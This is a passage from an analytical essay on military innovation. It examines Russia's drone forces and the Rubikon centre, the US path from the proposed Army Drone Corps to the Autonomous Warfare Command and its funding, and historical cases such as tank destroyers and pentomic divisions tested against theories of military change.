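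The plans are ambitious and not entirely consistent. One passage Parfonov summarises puts at least 204 drone battalions inside infantry and tank formations by 2028, but his list of the final force has only 150 battalions of all kinds. The Estonian service expects about 190 battalions. The 2026 stage had a funding shortfall of 77.7 billion roubles, roughly $900 million.

Recruitment is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reported that Russia was missing its monthly quotas. The plan for the year was to recruit 68,000 people on contract and transfer 10,000 from elsewhere in the armed forces, and the institute expected more transfers if civilians did not sign up. In November the ministry announced that it had met 98.7 percent of its selection plan (RIA Novosti's *План по отбору в войска беспилотных систем выполнили на 98,7%* (2026)). Both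 reports could be accurate if soldiers from other branches filled the gap. In that case the older arms are losing soldiers to the new branch, although they have kept their main tasks.

### Rubikon at the front

Rubikon had about 1,450 people in March 2025 and about 5,000 a year later, with posts for 9,000. Its research departments have groups for computer vision and artificial intelligence, and one for taking apart captured equipment. Manufacturers deliver drones straight to its detachments and hear about problems directly from the crews, while ordinary units have to wait for the ministry.

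A standard detachment grew from 149 posts to 474. The larger version has 30 crews for small attack quadcopters and 16 for fixed-wing attack drones. Another 16 crews fly reconnaissance drones, and half of these can also launch attack drones. Radar and jamming teams protect the detachment. It can therefore find a truck, attack it and defend its own pilots without help from neighbouring units.

Rubikon's crews mostly hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, supply vehicles, and the antennas and satellite terminals that keep Ukrainian drones connected, rather than attacking the trenches. A Ukrainian deputy commander called Komers told the Kyiv Independent (*Deadly, elite, and scaling*) that when two other elite Russian drone units arrived opposite him in the spring of 2025, Russian tactics changed completely within two or three days.

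The first clear success came in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had held since August 2024. Soon after Rubikon appeared there, the Ukrainian military reported that drones had almost completely cut its supply lines, according to CNN, and Ukrainian troops withdrew in early 2025. That summer, Russian drones forced the Ukrainian government to close part of the highway between Dobropillia and Kramatorsk, 25 to 54 kilometres from the front, to civilians. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) compares such attacks to bombers cutting off supplies just behind a battlefield. Small drones can hit the trucks that use a bridge, but they cannot bring down the bridge itself, as guided bombs did at Thanh Hoa.

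Rubikon published 31 videos of strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. These numbers show how much it chose to publish, and nobody has verified all the strikes. Rubikon's effect on other units may matter more than its own strikes. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told CNN that Rubikon was a leading problem for Ukraine partly because it trained other Russian drone crews.

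None of this produced a breakthrough. In the summer and autumn of 2025 Russia sent at least six Rubikon detachments, or parts of them, to the Pokrovsk area. Russian troops took most of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad but could not exploit a deep infiltration near Dobropillia in August. Ukraine sent assault regiments and its best drone units and stabilised the front.

Growth has also lowered Rubikon's quality. It relaxed its entry standards and took crews from ordinary regiments, which left those regiments with fewer drones overhead. Ukraine's Drone Line did the same to Ukrainian brigades. Rubikon now competes for people with the 50th Brigade, whose planned strength rose from 1,300 to 7,000. Rubikon's former commander, Colonel Sergei Budnikov, moved to that brigade and took about 600 people with him, so the branch may eventually take over Rubikon's role.

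### Drone sectors under ground commanders

Russia's ordinary drone crews improved through a separate effort, started by an army headquarters. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how the 2nd Combined Arms Army divided its 32 kilometres of front into drone sectors in the summer of 2025. Ten sectors covered the first five kilometres beyond the Ukrainian front line. Eight more covered the next five kilometres, where drone crews from the special forces, reconnaissance and artillery attacked supply routes with up to 560 drones a day. Rubikon covered everything beyond ten kilometres.

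The Central grouping extended the system to most of its front that summer and had about 1,700 drone crews by autumn. It left out naval infantry brigades, so even here control was incomplete. Other Russian armies drew different zones. The 6th Army, for example, gave one set of crews the first 25 kilometres and eight crews with longer-range drones the next ten. Ukrainian units facing the 6th Army described the system as effective.

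Under this arrangement, the Russian general responsible for a sector also decides where most of the drones go, whereas Ukraine's corps commanders usually have no authority over Brovdi's crews. The Russian system looks better suited to attacks that need infantry and drones to arrive together. But each army learns separately, a problem that Rubikon and the new branch are supposed to solve.

### What could explain the difference in results

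By late 2025 many Ukrainian soldiers thought they had lost their lead in drones, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute judged more cautiously that Russia had narrowed the gap. The new branch cannot be the main reason for Russia's gains, because Kursk and the attacks on the Donetsk roads came before the November announcement, when most of the branch's regiments were incomplete or did not exist. Stepanenko's fear that centralisation would slow Russia down did not come true in that period, but Rubikon was exempt from much of the bureaucracy she worried about.

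Rubikon is a better candidate, but it is impossible to separate the effect of its organisation from that of its privileges. It could choose its crews, offered higher pay and had plenty of drones. A Ukrainian unit with the same privileges might have done as well. In Kursk, Rubikon arrived at about the same time as large numbers of fibre-optic drones, and the published evidence does not show how much either would have achieved alone.

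Apart from the drone forces themselves, the most important difference between Russia and Ukraine is infantry. Kyrylo Veres, who commands Ukraine's K-2 brigade, said in December 2025 that Rubikon had cut the road from Izium to Sloviansk. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's secret weapon* (2025) argues that such successes depend on Russia's willingness to sacrifice its own infantry, and that Ukraine cannot sustain such losses. After drones cut off a position's supplies, infantry still have to take it. Russia had the men to do that, while Ukraine was short of infantry. Russian drones may therefore look more effective than Ukrainian ones partly because more soldiers followed them.

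Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that Russian orders for Chinese drone parts ran to May 2026 and that other buyers were waiting behind them. Russia could make an estimated 19,000 quadcopters a day, yet Parfonov credits Ukraine with more quadcopter attacks in early 2026.

The results of 2026 are also hard to attribute to a single cause. In February SpaceX cut off the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops were using, which disrupted their command posts and some of their drones. Ukraine counted 18 percent fewer Russian FPV drone attacks that month and attributed the fall partly to its own strikes on drone depots. Russia was also converting its drone regiments into brigades at the time, so a change in their performance that spring could have come from the reorganisation, the loss of Starlink or the strikes on the depots.

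## The United States from the Drone Corps bill to the Autonomous Warfare Command, 2024–2026

On 11 June 2024, the day Ukraine's armed forces formally established their drone branch, the White House opposed creating a Drone Corps in the US Army. The House of Representatives was about to pass its annual defence bill, which would have made the corps a basic branch of the Army, like infantry and aviation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Create a U.S. Army Drone Corps* (2024), the Army had 20 basic branches, the newest being cyber, created in 2014.

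### The Army's case against a Drone Corps

The corps would have run the Army's drones of up to 1,320 pounds and its defences against enemy drones, and it would have recruited and trained the people who used them. Larger drones such as the Gray Eagle would have stayed with the Aviation Branch, which at the time also had the medium-sized drones. Air defence units then typically had the counter-drone systems. Small drones belonged to no branch, because the Army treated them much like machine guns, as weapons any unit might carry.

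Supporters of the corps wanted specialised training and official acknowledgement that drones had become common on the battlefield. The Biden administration replied that a corps would create "an unwarranted degree of specialization", and that the Army secretary could already set up branches without a new law. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, told senators he expected every formation at every level to have drones. Gabe Camarillo, the Army's second-ranking civilian, said a new branch would not help the Army buy anything faster, according to DefenseScoop's *White House bashes idea of creating Army Drone Corps*.

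George instead wanted existing units to absorb drones. He had picked three units to test new equipment and reorganise themselves while they trained and deployed, a policy he called "transforming in contact". This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves the choices about drones to officers from the older branches, as the French army did with its tanks. Congress left the Drone Corps out of the final bill.

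### Hollenbeck's experimental formation

Hollenbeck, who had commanded a battalion of tanks and infantry, thought it was too early for a new branch and that George's policy was promising but incomplete. He called the Drone Corps "a people solution to a tactics and technology problem", because the Army would be designing careers before it knew what the work was. But he expected the infantry, artillery, aviation and intelligence branches to see drones mainly as a way to do their existing jobs better, so none would fund an entirely new way of fighting.

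He illustrates the gap with the work of a Ukrainian drone crew. Many soldiers can learn to fly a simple drone, but it is much harder to slip into an area that enemy drones patrol, launch unseen, find a path through the jamming and time an attack with crews elsewhere doing different jobs. That takes a practised team, which is why Ukraine needed special drone units even though ordinary infantry had drones too.

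His solution is a deployable drone formation under the commander of an ordinary division or corps, with no monopoly on drones. The model is the 11th Air Assault Division, which the Army set up in 1963 to test what a division could do with helicopters carrying its infantry and guns. It held large exercises in the Carolinas in 1964, became the 1st Cavalry Division the next year and went to Vietnam. The Army did not make aviation a basic branch until 1983, 20 years after it set up the division.

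The history supports Hollenbeck on the order of events, but it also suggests that experiments are hard to start. The 11th Air Assault Division existed largely because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told the Army in 1962 that its ideas about helicopters were too timid. Britain's Experimental Mechanised Force of 1927, also a trial formation, settled very little because both sides could explain away the results. A peacetime drone formation would have the same trouble, although its officers could check their findings against reports from crews in Ukraine.

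Hollenbeck writes that the Army normally takes about two years to get money for a new capability after deciding on it. He cites two Army writers who counted four generations of drone tactics and technology in the first two years of the war in Ukraine. A trial formation that bought its equipment in the usual way would always be testing outdated drones. Its commander would need purchasing authority, which the Pentagon reorganised next.

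### The drone portfolio office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first delegated decisions about drones, and in July 2025 he let commanders as junior as colonels buy and test small ones. Later that year the Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, to buy cheap drones in bulk. (Several sources, including the Senate's, use "Working" instead of "Warfare".) The group took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme that had tried to field thousands of expendable drones within two years, mainly for a potential war in the Pacific.

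A year later Hegseth moved authority sharply upwards. On 29 June 2026 he created the office of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, whose head answers to the deputy defense secretary. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, describes its powers:

- It decides whether a drone programme moves from one stage of development to the next, and it can sign the contracts.
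- It can order the services, through the Pentagon's comptroller, to shift money between programmes.
- It can stop any of the systems it oversees from reaching the field.
- Every part of the department has to clear its drone plans with the office before talking to Congress.

Admiral Moffett saved naval aviation in the 1920s partly by bypassing his opponents and taking his case to Congress. A service officer who wanted to do the same for an unpopular drone would now need the central office's permission.

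The office covers small and medium drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone weapons and the software that guides them. It does not cover the largest programmes, so the Air Force kept its uncrewed wingmen and the Navy kept its tanker and patrol drones. The services therefore lost control of the cheap systems but kept the expensive ones, which matter most to their budgets. DAWG moved under the new office, but its staff and posts stayed where they were.

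The office might buy faster than four services working separately, but giving one buyer so much power is risky. In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, described visiting a special forces unit in Alabama that was using six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. He wanted to pick one or two for the whole formation. That would simplify training but make a bad choice more damaging, a risk the interwar Navy had avoided by buying aircraft in small batches.

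### From a subordinate headquarters to a full command

In the United States, the armed services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them. A combatant command is a joint headquarters under a four-star officer that runs operations in one region, such as the Pacific, or for one function, such as transport. It borrows its units from the services.

In April 2026 Hegseth planned a smaller sub-unified command for drones. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* defines this as a joint headquarters inside a larger combatant command. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, was already forming its own autonomous warfare group.

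In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and proposed a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its staff said that the drone branches in Ukraine and Russia had influenced the idea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Replicator had also influenced it, because that program had bought drones without settling who would form and train the units to use them. The committee considered creating a new armed service or leaving the matter to the existing ones, but chose a command after what one official called a "very long, very spirited" debate.

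At that briefing, a staff member said the command should hand the job of building uncrewed forces to the services "sometime in the future" (Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026)). This suggests that the senators expected the arrangement to be temporary, as Britain's Machine Gun Corps was.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Despite the name, it would handle drones that people steer as well as autonomous weapons.

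Hegseth promised the command "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that normally only a service has, but he did not list them. The Senate committee's version gave the command special powers to test weapons, a limited power to buy them, and responsibility for forming forces, joint training and making equipment work together (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Hegseth also talked of combining buying and fighting in one organisation, so that operators and engineers could change a weapon together in the field.

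A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare all this. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader who ran the Pentagon's office for commercial technology. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who had led the development of uncrewed systems. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in heavy armour. Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France went on to win the war. English archers had already used the longbow to beat the French at Crécy in 1346, and in both battles they fought beside armoured men on foot, so Agincourt is a better example of combined arms than of a new weapon replacing an old one.

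Hegseth also said that each military department would introduce new job specialties for autonomous warfare, because the forces needed "institutional knowledge and career paths" (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later he added that each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A drone specialist would therefore still belong to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps or Space Force, and that service's boards would decide on promotions. By Rosen's theory, the new specialties matter more than the four-star headquarters, and much depends on whether those boards treat them as a route to senior command.

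### The precedent of Special Operations Command

Punaro (2026), in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command*, compares the plan with the decision that created Special Operations Command. In April 1980 a mission by American special forces to rescue hostages in Iran ended with a collision in the desert that killed eight servicemen, and the invasion of Grenada in 1983 exposed more problems in getting units from different services to work together. The services had underfunded their special forces and offered the officers in them poor career prospects. In 1986 Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a joint command for these forces, over the objections of the military's leaders, and it opened in April 1987.

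The law gave the command its own line in the defence budget and the power to buy equipment specific to special operations, both of which combatant commands usually lack. The services went on paying for ordinary equipment and salaries. In the same month the Army made its Special Forces a basic branch, so officers no longer had to return to the infantry to have a career.

The results took time but were substantial. General Hugh Shelton went from leading Special Operations Command to chairing the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1997, which made him the country's most senior officer. Civilian pressure created the command, as Posen would expect. About a decade later a promotion path was taking its people into senior posts, which fits Rosen's account. The case is an addition because no older arm lost its main task. The services could still delay, and the Marine Corps did not contribute a component until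 2006.

The comparison with special operations is useful for budgets and careers but works less well for the weapons themselves. Special operations units already existed in 1986 and did jobs that most soldiers never do, so Congress could gather them under one commander without taking anything away from an infantry battalion. Nearly every battalion needs drones, and a command that tried to own them all would recreate the quarrel between the Royal Navy and the RAF over carrier aircraft. The more plausible model is a command that owns a few specialist units and sets standards for the rest, roughly as Russia's drone headquarters does.

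Having its own budget line has not protected Special Operations Command from tight budgets either. At a hearing in April 2026, a senator quoted the command's previous head on "years of flat budgets" and a 14 percent loss of buying power (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The senator added that the Pentagon had not spent all of a one-time $1.6 billion increase on the purpose Congress intended. The Autonomous Warfare Command depends on one-time money far more than Special Operations Command does.

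### Congress after the elections

The House passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Stassis (2026), in *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). The Senate committee had approved its version, which included the robotics command, by 18 to 9 in June. The Arms Control Association describes the provision as a mandate, but the committee's summary uses the word "permitting". Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who backed the provision and voted against the bill as a whole, called it "permissive, not mandatory".

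In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. On 30 November West and Strasiser sent the department's leaders a one-page memo with a schedule. The services were to receive directions on career fields by 4 December, the project was to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December, and the Pentagon was to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command was to begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress did not act, they wrote, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had.

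The president can establish a new combatant command under existing law, as Donald Trump did with Space Command, although Vincent writes that one needs legislation. But the president cannot give it a budget or powers that belong by law to the services. Without Congress, the United States could therefore probably have the headquarters by October 2027, though not much of what was meant to distinguish it. The Senate, which Democrats control, would also have to confirm the commander.

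Kaine's vote suggests that the command itself is not a party issue, though its funding is. The administration asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the $226 million it had received the year before. It put $53.6 billion of that in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Kaine and senior Senate appropriators objected to funding defence in this way, and by September Breaking Defense considered the bill increasingly unlikely to pass. In October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the command's start-up money also depended on the bill. Republicans had until January to pass such a bill without Democratic votes.

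The Senate's appropriators offered a much smaller sum through the ordinary budget. Their November bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress depends on predictable yearly increases and that no progress "will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone". It adds that almost a year after Congress approved the previous reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

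The appropriators also spread the drone money across the services, which works against the central command. If that becomes law, the new commander will have to persuade the Army, Navy and Air Force to spend their own funds on the command's priorities.

| Fiscal year 2027 | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, in the reconciliation bill | $53.6 billion | Requested; passage in doubt |
| DAWG, in the ordinary budget | $1 billion | Requested; House appropriators agreed in June |
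| Drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | Senate appropriators' bill |
| F-35 fighters, including development | $14 billion | Senate appropriators' bill |
| Shipbuilding | $42 billion | Senate appropriators' bill |
| The whole Marine Corps | $52.8 billion | Requested |

The $6.2 billion probably leaves out some large uncrewed aircraft, such as the Air Force's wingmen, for which the service requested about $2.5 billion. Even with those added, all the drones would cost less than the F-35 alone, whereas under the administration's request they would cost more. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare* points out that DAWG would receive more than the Marine Corps.

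### What the older arms gave up

The Marine Corps made the largest recent cuts to pay for new weapons, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2020 its commandant, General David Berger, announced that the corps would give up all its tanks. It closed three tank battalions and handed more than 400 tanks to the Army. Berger also planned to reduce the batteries of towed guns from 21 to five and to cut several helicopter squadrons and 12,000 people. He expected no extra money, so the savings were to fund anti-ship missiles, rocket artillery and twice as many drone squadrons.

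The Marines' tank crews lost their task, their units and their budget. This resembles replacement, except that the missiles and drones that received the money did not take over the tank's job of fighting alongside infantry, which Berger left to the Army. His main reason for giving up tanks was a possible war with China across the islands of the western Pacific, where heavy tanks are hard to move and the Marines would need to sink ships. Several retired generals objected that the corps was giving up combined arms for a single kind of war. The Marines' situation is also close to the "wicked mismatch" that Kuo blames for Britain's bet on the tank. No war has yet tested Berger's decision.

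Drones mattered most directly in Army aviation. In February 2024 the Army cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion on it, and George explained that the war in Ukraine had shown how much aerial reconnaissance had changed. In 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to reduce its crewed attack helicopter units and add swarms of cheap drones. The Army decided to remove one air cavalry squadron, a unit of Apache helicopters that scouts for the division, from each active aviation brigade. It also planned to cut about 6,500 of its roughly 30,000 aviation posts over two years.

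For the air cavalry this is close to replacement, because scouting was its main task and drones are taking it over. The Aviation Branch as a whole has lost much less. It still flies attack and transport helicopters and operates the Army's larger drones, and some of the savings from the scout helicopter went to other helicopters. The Senate's 2027 bill adds $360 million for more Chinooks and supports $2.1 billion for a new assault aircraft.

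Other cancellations had little to do with drones. In 2025 the Army stopped buying the M10 Booker, a light tank for infantry units, mainly because it had grown too heavy for its purpose. The same round of cuts ended purchases of the Gray Eagle drone. The Army kept its Abrams tanks and went on developing a lighter version, so drones have not displaced the American armour branch any more than they have the Ukrainian one.

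These savings are far too small to pay for what the administration wants. The $2 billion already spent on the scout helicopter would cover about two weeks of DAWG's full request. Nearly all the new drone money was to come on top of the existing budget, which is how armed forces avoid choosing between arms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, acknowledged in June that without the extra money the department would have to make trade-offs "against exquisite weapons and systems", its most advanced and costly equipment, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*.

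A steel shortage forced the US Navy to stop work on new battleships in 1942. By contrast, the Senate's appropriators added 25 F-35s to the budget in November 2026 at a cost of $4.1 billion, more than the extra money they gave DAWG.

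## What the cases share and where they differ

The American services have so far given up few units because of drones. The older cases look similar when the outcomes for the weapon, the branch and the armed service are considered separately. The table applies the five questions to all seven cases, and its last three columns give the outcome for the older weapon, the branches and the service as a whole.

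| Case | Owner | First job | What older arms lost | Specialists in senior command | What combat showed | Older weapon | Branches | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, 1916–45 | Infantry or cavalry in France and, until 1940, the US; own arm in Britain and Germany | Supporting infantry | Horses; in the US, the cavalry's attack role | Few in Britain; ex-cavalrymen in the US | Tanks need the other arms | Replacement (horse) | Absorption in France, addition elsewhere | Absorption |
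| Carriers, 1918–45 | Navy; in Britain the air force owned the aircraft until 1939 | Scouting and spotting | The battleship's main task and new ships | Yes in the US, by 1942 | Carriers sank fleets but needed escorts | Replacement (battleship) | Aviators rose beside surface officers | Absorption, late in Britain |
| Guided munitions, 1943–2003 | Existing squadrons | Bombing | Little beyond the unguided bomb's role | No separate specialists | A few bombs did the work of hundreds | Replacement (unguided bomb) | Absorption | Absorption |
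| Remotely piloted aircraft, 1994–2026 | US Air Force, also the Army | Surveillance | About 250 fighters in 2010 | None has led the service | Useful against weak air defences | Addition | Addition | Absorption |
| Ukraine's drones | Brigades, then also a branch | Scouting, correcting artillery | The tank's massed breakthrough; artillery's lead in casualties | Only inside the drone branch | Drones cause most casualties; infantry hold ground | Partial replacement | Absorption and addition | Absorption |
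| Russia's drones | Ordinary units, Rubikon, then also a branch | Scouting, then strikes | Soldiers; the tank's massed breakthrough | A former tank officer leads the branch | Drones cut roads; infantry had to follow | Partial replacement | Absorption and addition | Absorption |
| US drone organisations, 2024–26 | The services; a joint command planned | Scouting | Some Army air cavalry squadrons | Too early | No test yet | Scout helicopter close to replacement | Mostly absorption | Undecided |

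Replacement is common among weapons and rare among branches, and no armed service lost its main task. This is partly because a service owns dozens of weapons and several branches, so it can lose one without much danger to itself. Still, these seven cases offer no precedent for a new weapon eliminating a whole army or navy.

### Fit with an existing job

Every weapon in the table except guided bombs began in a supporting role, so that starting role cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Guided bombs did the bomber's own work from the start, and existing squadrons absorbed them, as Christensen's theory would suggest. Yet the US Air Force neglected them for most of two decades, so armed forces can be slow to adopt even a weapon that fits their existing work.

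The carrier is evidence that a weapon introduced to support an older one need not remain in that role. Terry Pierce, a retired navy captain, recommends starting in a supporting role as a strategy. Scott, Kaahaaina and Stock (2019), in *Innovation in the Military*, summarise his advice: a disruptive weapon needs a respected senior protector, several small teams, promotion for its junior officers, and a disguise as an improvement to the existing way of fighting. They cite the carrier's early service to the battleship as an example of such a disguise, "whether it was intentional or not". Counting accidental disguises weakens the theory, because nearly every new weapon then had one, including those that stayed minor.

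A better way to separate the cases is by whether the new weapon could do the older arm's whole main task without it. Carrier aircraft could sink a fleet with no battleship present, and armoured cars could scout without horses. Tanks could not hold ground without infantry, and drones cannot either. But nobody could be sure of this beforehand. In 1925 the carrier seemed to depend on the battleship, and Liddell Hart thought the tank did not depend on any other arm.

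### Threat to the people in charge

Horowitz's point about the status of a service's elite fits the US Air Force well. Its bomber command resisted the air-launched cruise missile, and the service kept requiring officers to fly armed drones through years of shortages.

Other cases fit less well. American surface admirals accepted the carrier, and the Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets quickly. The admirals still commanded escorts and whole fleets, and fighter pilots will direct the jets. Ukraine's brigade commanders also had little reason to object to drone companies under their own orders. Officers seem to resist the loss of command more than the technology. The evidence for their motives is mostly indirect, though, and several of their objections were sound, since lasers worked badly in European weather and Reapers are easy to shoot down.

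### Promotion paths

American carrier aviation is the best evidence for Rosen's argument. Congress reserved commands for aviators in 1926, and by 1942 an aviator led the US Navy. The Royal Navy had no comparable path to command for aviators and continued to treat aircraft mainly as scouts.

The US Armored Force and Ukraine's drone branch count against Rosen's argument, because both grew within a few years without a generation of specialists to draw on. He could reply that neither put specialists in charge of everyone else, since the Armored Force's leading generals were cavalrymen and Brovdi commands only drone units. The Royal Tank Corps is harder for him to explain. It gave officers a career in tanks from 1917, but in 1937 the British army still did not give command of its first Mobile Division to an advocate of the tank.

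### War and peace

Rosen also held that major change comes more easily in peace. German officers settled on the panzer division in peacetime, and the US Navy ordered its first *Essex*-class carriers before Pearl Harbor. But Ukraine and Russia created their drone units during a war.

Haelig explains in *Contemporary American Military Innovation* that, in Rosen's account, change can be fast in wartime because heavy losses open posts for younger officers and units can try a weapon against the enemy it is meant for. The American wars after 2001 offered neither advantage, since few officers died by the standards of earlier wars and the opponents were weak. Haelig therefore classes the period as neither war nor peace. The Predator and Reaper matured during it without being tested against the kind of enemy that worried the Air Force most.

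A service can ignore even good evidence from combat if it expects the next war to be different. American guided bombs proved effective over North Vietnam in 1972, but the Air Force was preparing for a war in Central Europe.

### Shrinking budgets

Kuo blames harmful change on shrinking resources combined with growing commitments, and the British army between the wars is his strongest case. But shortage alone did not cause the same harm elsewhere. The US Navy of the 1920s and 1930s bought aircraft in small batches and learned from them, and the steel shortage of 1942 pushed it towards the right ships.

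Shortage affects the older arms more regularly, and they tend to lose units when materials, money or people run short. Battleship construction lost its steel, the Marine Corps gave up its tanks because it expected no extra money, and the Air Force retired fighters partly to free people for drones. Ukraine is the main exception, because it is desperately short of infantrymen but has not cut their posts. When money is plentiful, a service can avoid choosing between old and new weapons. Congress ordered both battleships and carriers in 1940, and in 2026 the Trump administration asked for drone money on top of the existing budget.

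### Civilian pressure

Many cases support Posen's theory. Congress gave naval aviation its bureau, Carter's cancellation of the B-1 opened the way for the cruise missile, Gates pushed for more drone patrols, and Zelensky and Fedorov pushed for Ukraine's drone units. Other cases count against it. A general created the US Armored Force, and Air Force generals took up and armed the Predator. The German army committed itself to mechanised forces of all arms before Hitler came to power, although it formed the panzer divisions under his rearmament programme.

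Civilians succeeded most often when they had allies in uniform, as Congress did with Moffett. The House of Representatives had few such allies in 2024, and its proposed Drone Corps failed. Carter succeeded without much support from the bomber generals, but he only had to refuse to buy an aircraft. Presidents find it much harder to make officers promote specialists in a weapon those officers dislike.

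None of the six explanations covers all seven cases. Captain Bradd Hayes of the US Navy, quoted by Haelig, reached a similar conclusion in case studies for the Pentagon in 1994, finding that "no one theory of innovation proved dominant". The explanations are more useful as answers to separate questions. Danger and civilian pressure mostly affect when a service acts. The interests of its leaders affect who operates the weapon, and promotion rules affect whether the operators ever gain a say over other people's budgets. Shortage affects whether an older arm pays for the change.

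### Three changes that failed

Tanks and carriers are famous because they mattered. Changes that armies later abandoned are a useful check on explanations drawn from them.

#### Tank destroyers, 1941–1946

In 1939 the US Army split responsibility for stopping tanks between the infantry and the field artillery, which stalled the work. On 3 December 1941 the War Department started a separate tank destroyer force. Under the plan described in *Seek, Strike, and Destroy* (Gabel, 1985), battalions of fast, thinly armoured vehicles with powerful guns would wait in reserve, then rush together to meet a mass of German tanks. The force had its own training centre and doctrine, and the backing of Marshall and General Lesley McNair, who trained the army's ground forces.

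The planners of the American tank destroyer force had expected attacks by tanks alone, but panzer divisions brought infantry and artillery with them. A tank destroyer battalion had three companies of tank destroyers, about one company's worth of infantry and no general-purpose artillery. The Germans were also mostly on the defensive by the time American armies met them in strength. Field commanders dropped the doctrine and spread the vehicles among their divisions, where they did well as assault guns and extra artillery. A sample of 49 battalions destroyed an average of 34 tanks and self-propelled guns each.

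When ten panzer divisions attacked through the Ardennes in December 1944, the tank destroyers were too scattered to mass, but small groups of them helped stop the attack. Of the thirteen group headquarters meant to lead several battalions at once, nine worked mainly as advisers on antitank defence, and some supervised rest centres. A new tank, the M-26, reached Europe in early 1945 with the same gun as the best tank destroyer and thicker armour. The training centre closed in November 1945, and the army disbanded the last battalion a year later. Many of the officers went to the infantry.

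The tank destroyers faced a serious threat in wartime and had a separate organisation and the support of the Chief of Staff. Several of the explanations above would therefore have predicted a lasting new arm, and an observer in 1942 would have recorded a successful addition. But the tank destroyers had no job that they could do alone, and they depended on a few patrons. General Andrew Bruce, who built the force, left to command a division in 1943, and McNair died in July 1944.

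#### Pentomic divisions, 1955–1963

The US Army reorganised its divisions for nuclear war in the mid-1950s, when President Dwight Eisenhower's defence policy rested on nuclear weapons and the army was short of money and purpose. The new "pentomic" infantry division replaced three regiments with five smaller battle groups, which could spread out to survive a nuclear strike. Planners expected it to need about 14,000 soldiers instead of 17,700. Generals from the parachute forces, who wanted an army that could travel entirely by air, strongly influenced the design. *The Airborne Influence on Atomic Warfare*, a chapter in a history of these officers, comments that the atomic army "might as well have been the airborne army".

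*Sixty Years of Reorganizing for Combat* (1999), a US Army history of twelve division redesigns from the Combat Studies Institute, describes a 1955 test in Nevada in which the army put an armoured force 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton nuclear explosion. The troops could fire their weapons within 30 seconds, which the army took as early proof that a battle group could survive. The test did not show that anyone could command a division of five battle groups. General Paul Freeman later said of that design, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it." A division commander had to deal with sixteen subordinate units, too many for the radios of the day, and the administration declined to pay for enough artillery and transport aircraft.

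From 1962 the army changed to the ROAD division (Reorganization Objective Army Divisions), which had three brigades and closely resembled the armoured division of the Second World War. The army was growing again, by 31,000 soldiers in two years, and it trained and tested two new divisions before converting the others. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, uses the pentomic and ROAD divisions as one of its three comparisons. They suit the theory well, except that the pentomic division never fought, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would have failed in battle.

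#### The high-technology division, 1980–1988

In 1980 the army's Chief of Staff, General Edward Meyer, told the 9th Infantry Division to redesign itself as a light force that could fly to the Middle East and use new technology instead of heavy equipment. The division could design and test its own organisation, largely outside the usual channels. Key equipment never arrived, including a fast attack vehicle that Congress did not fund, so the troops trained with substitutes. Meyer's successor, General John Wickham, preferred a different kind of light division, and the experiment had reached a dead end by 1987.

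The Combat Studies Institute concludes that a reorganisation imposed from above fails when its author leaves, unless the wider army supports it. Wickham's project supports this conclusion, since he won over the senior commanders first and the 7th Infantry Division converted smoothly. But the institute also notes that every light division since 1943 has had trouble with fighting power and supply. It counts the 7th as a success because the army adopted the design, and adoption is easily mistaken for success in war.

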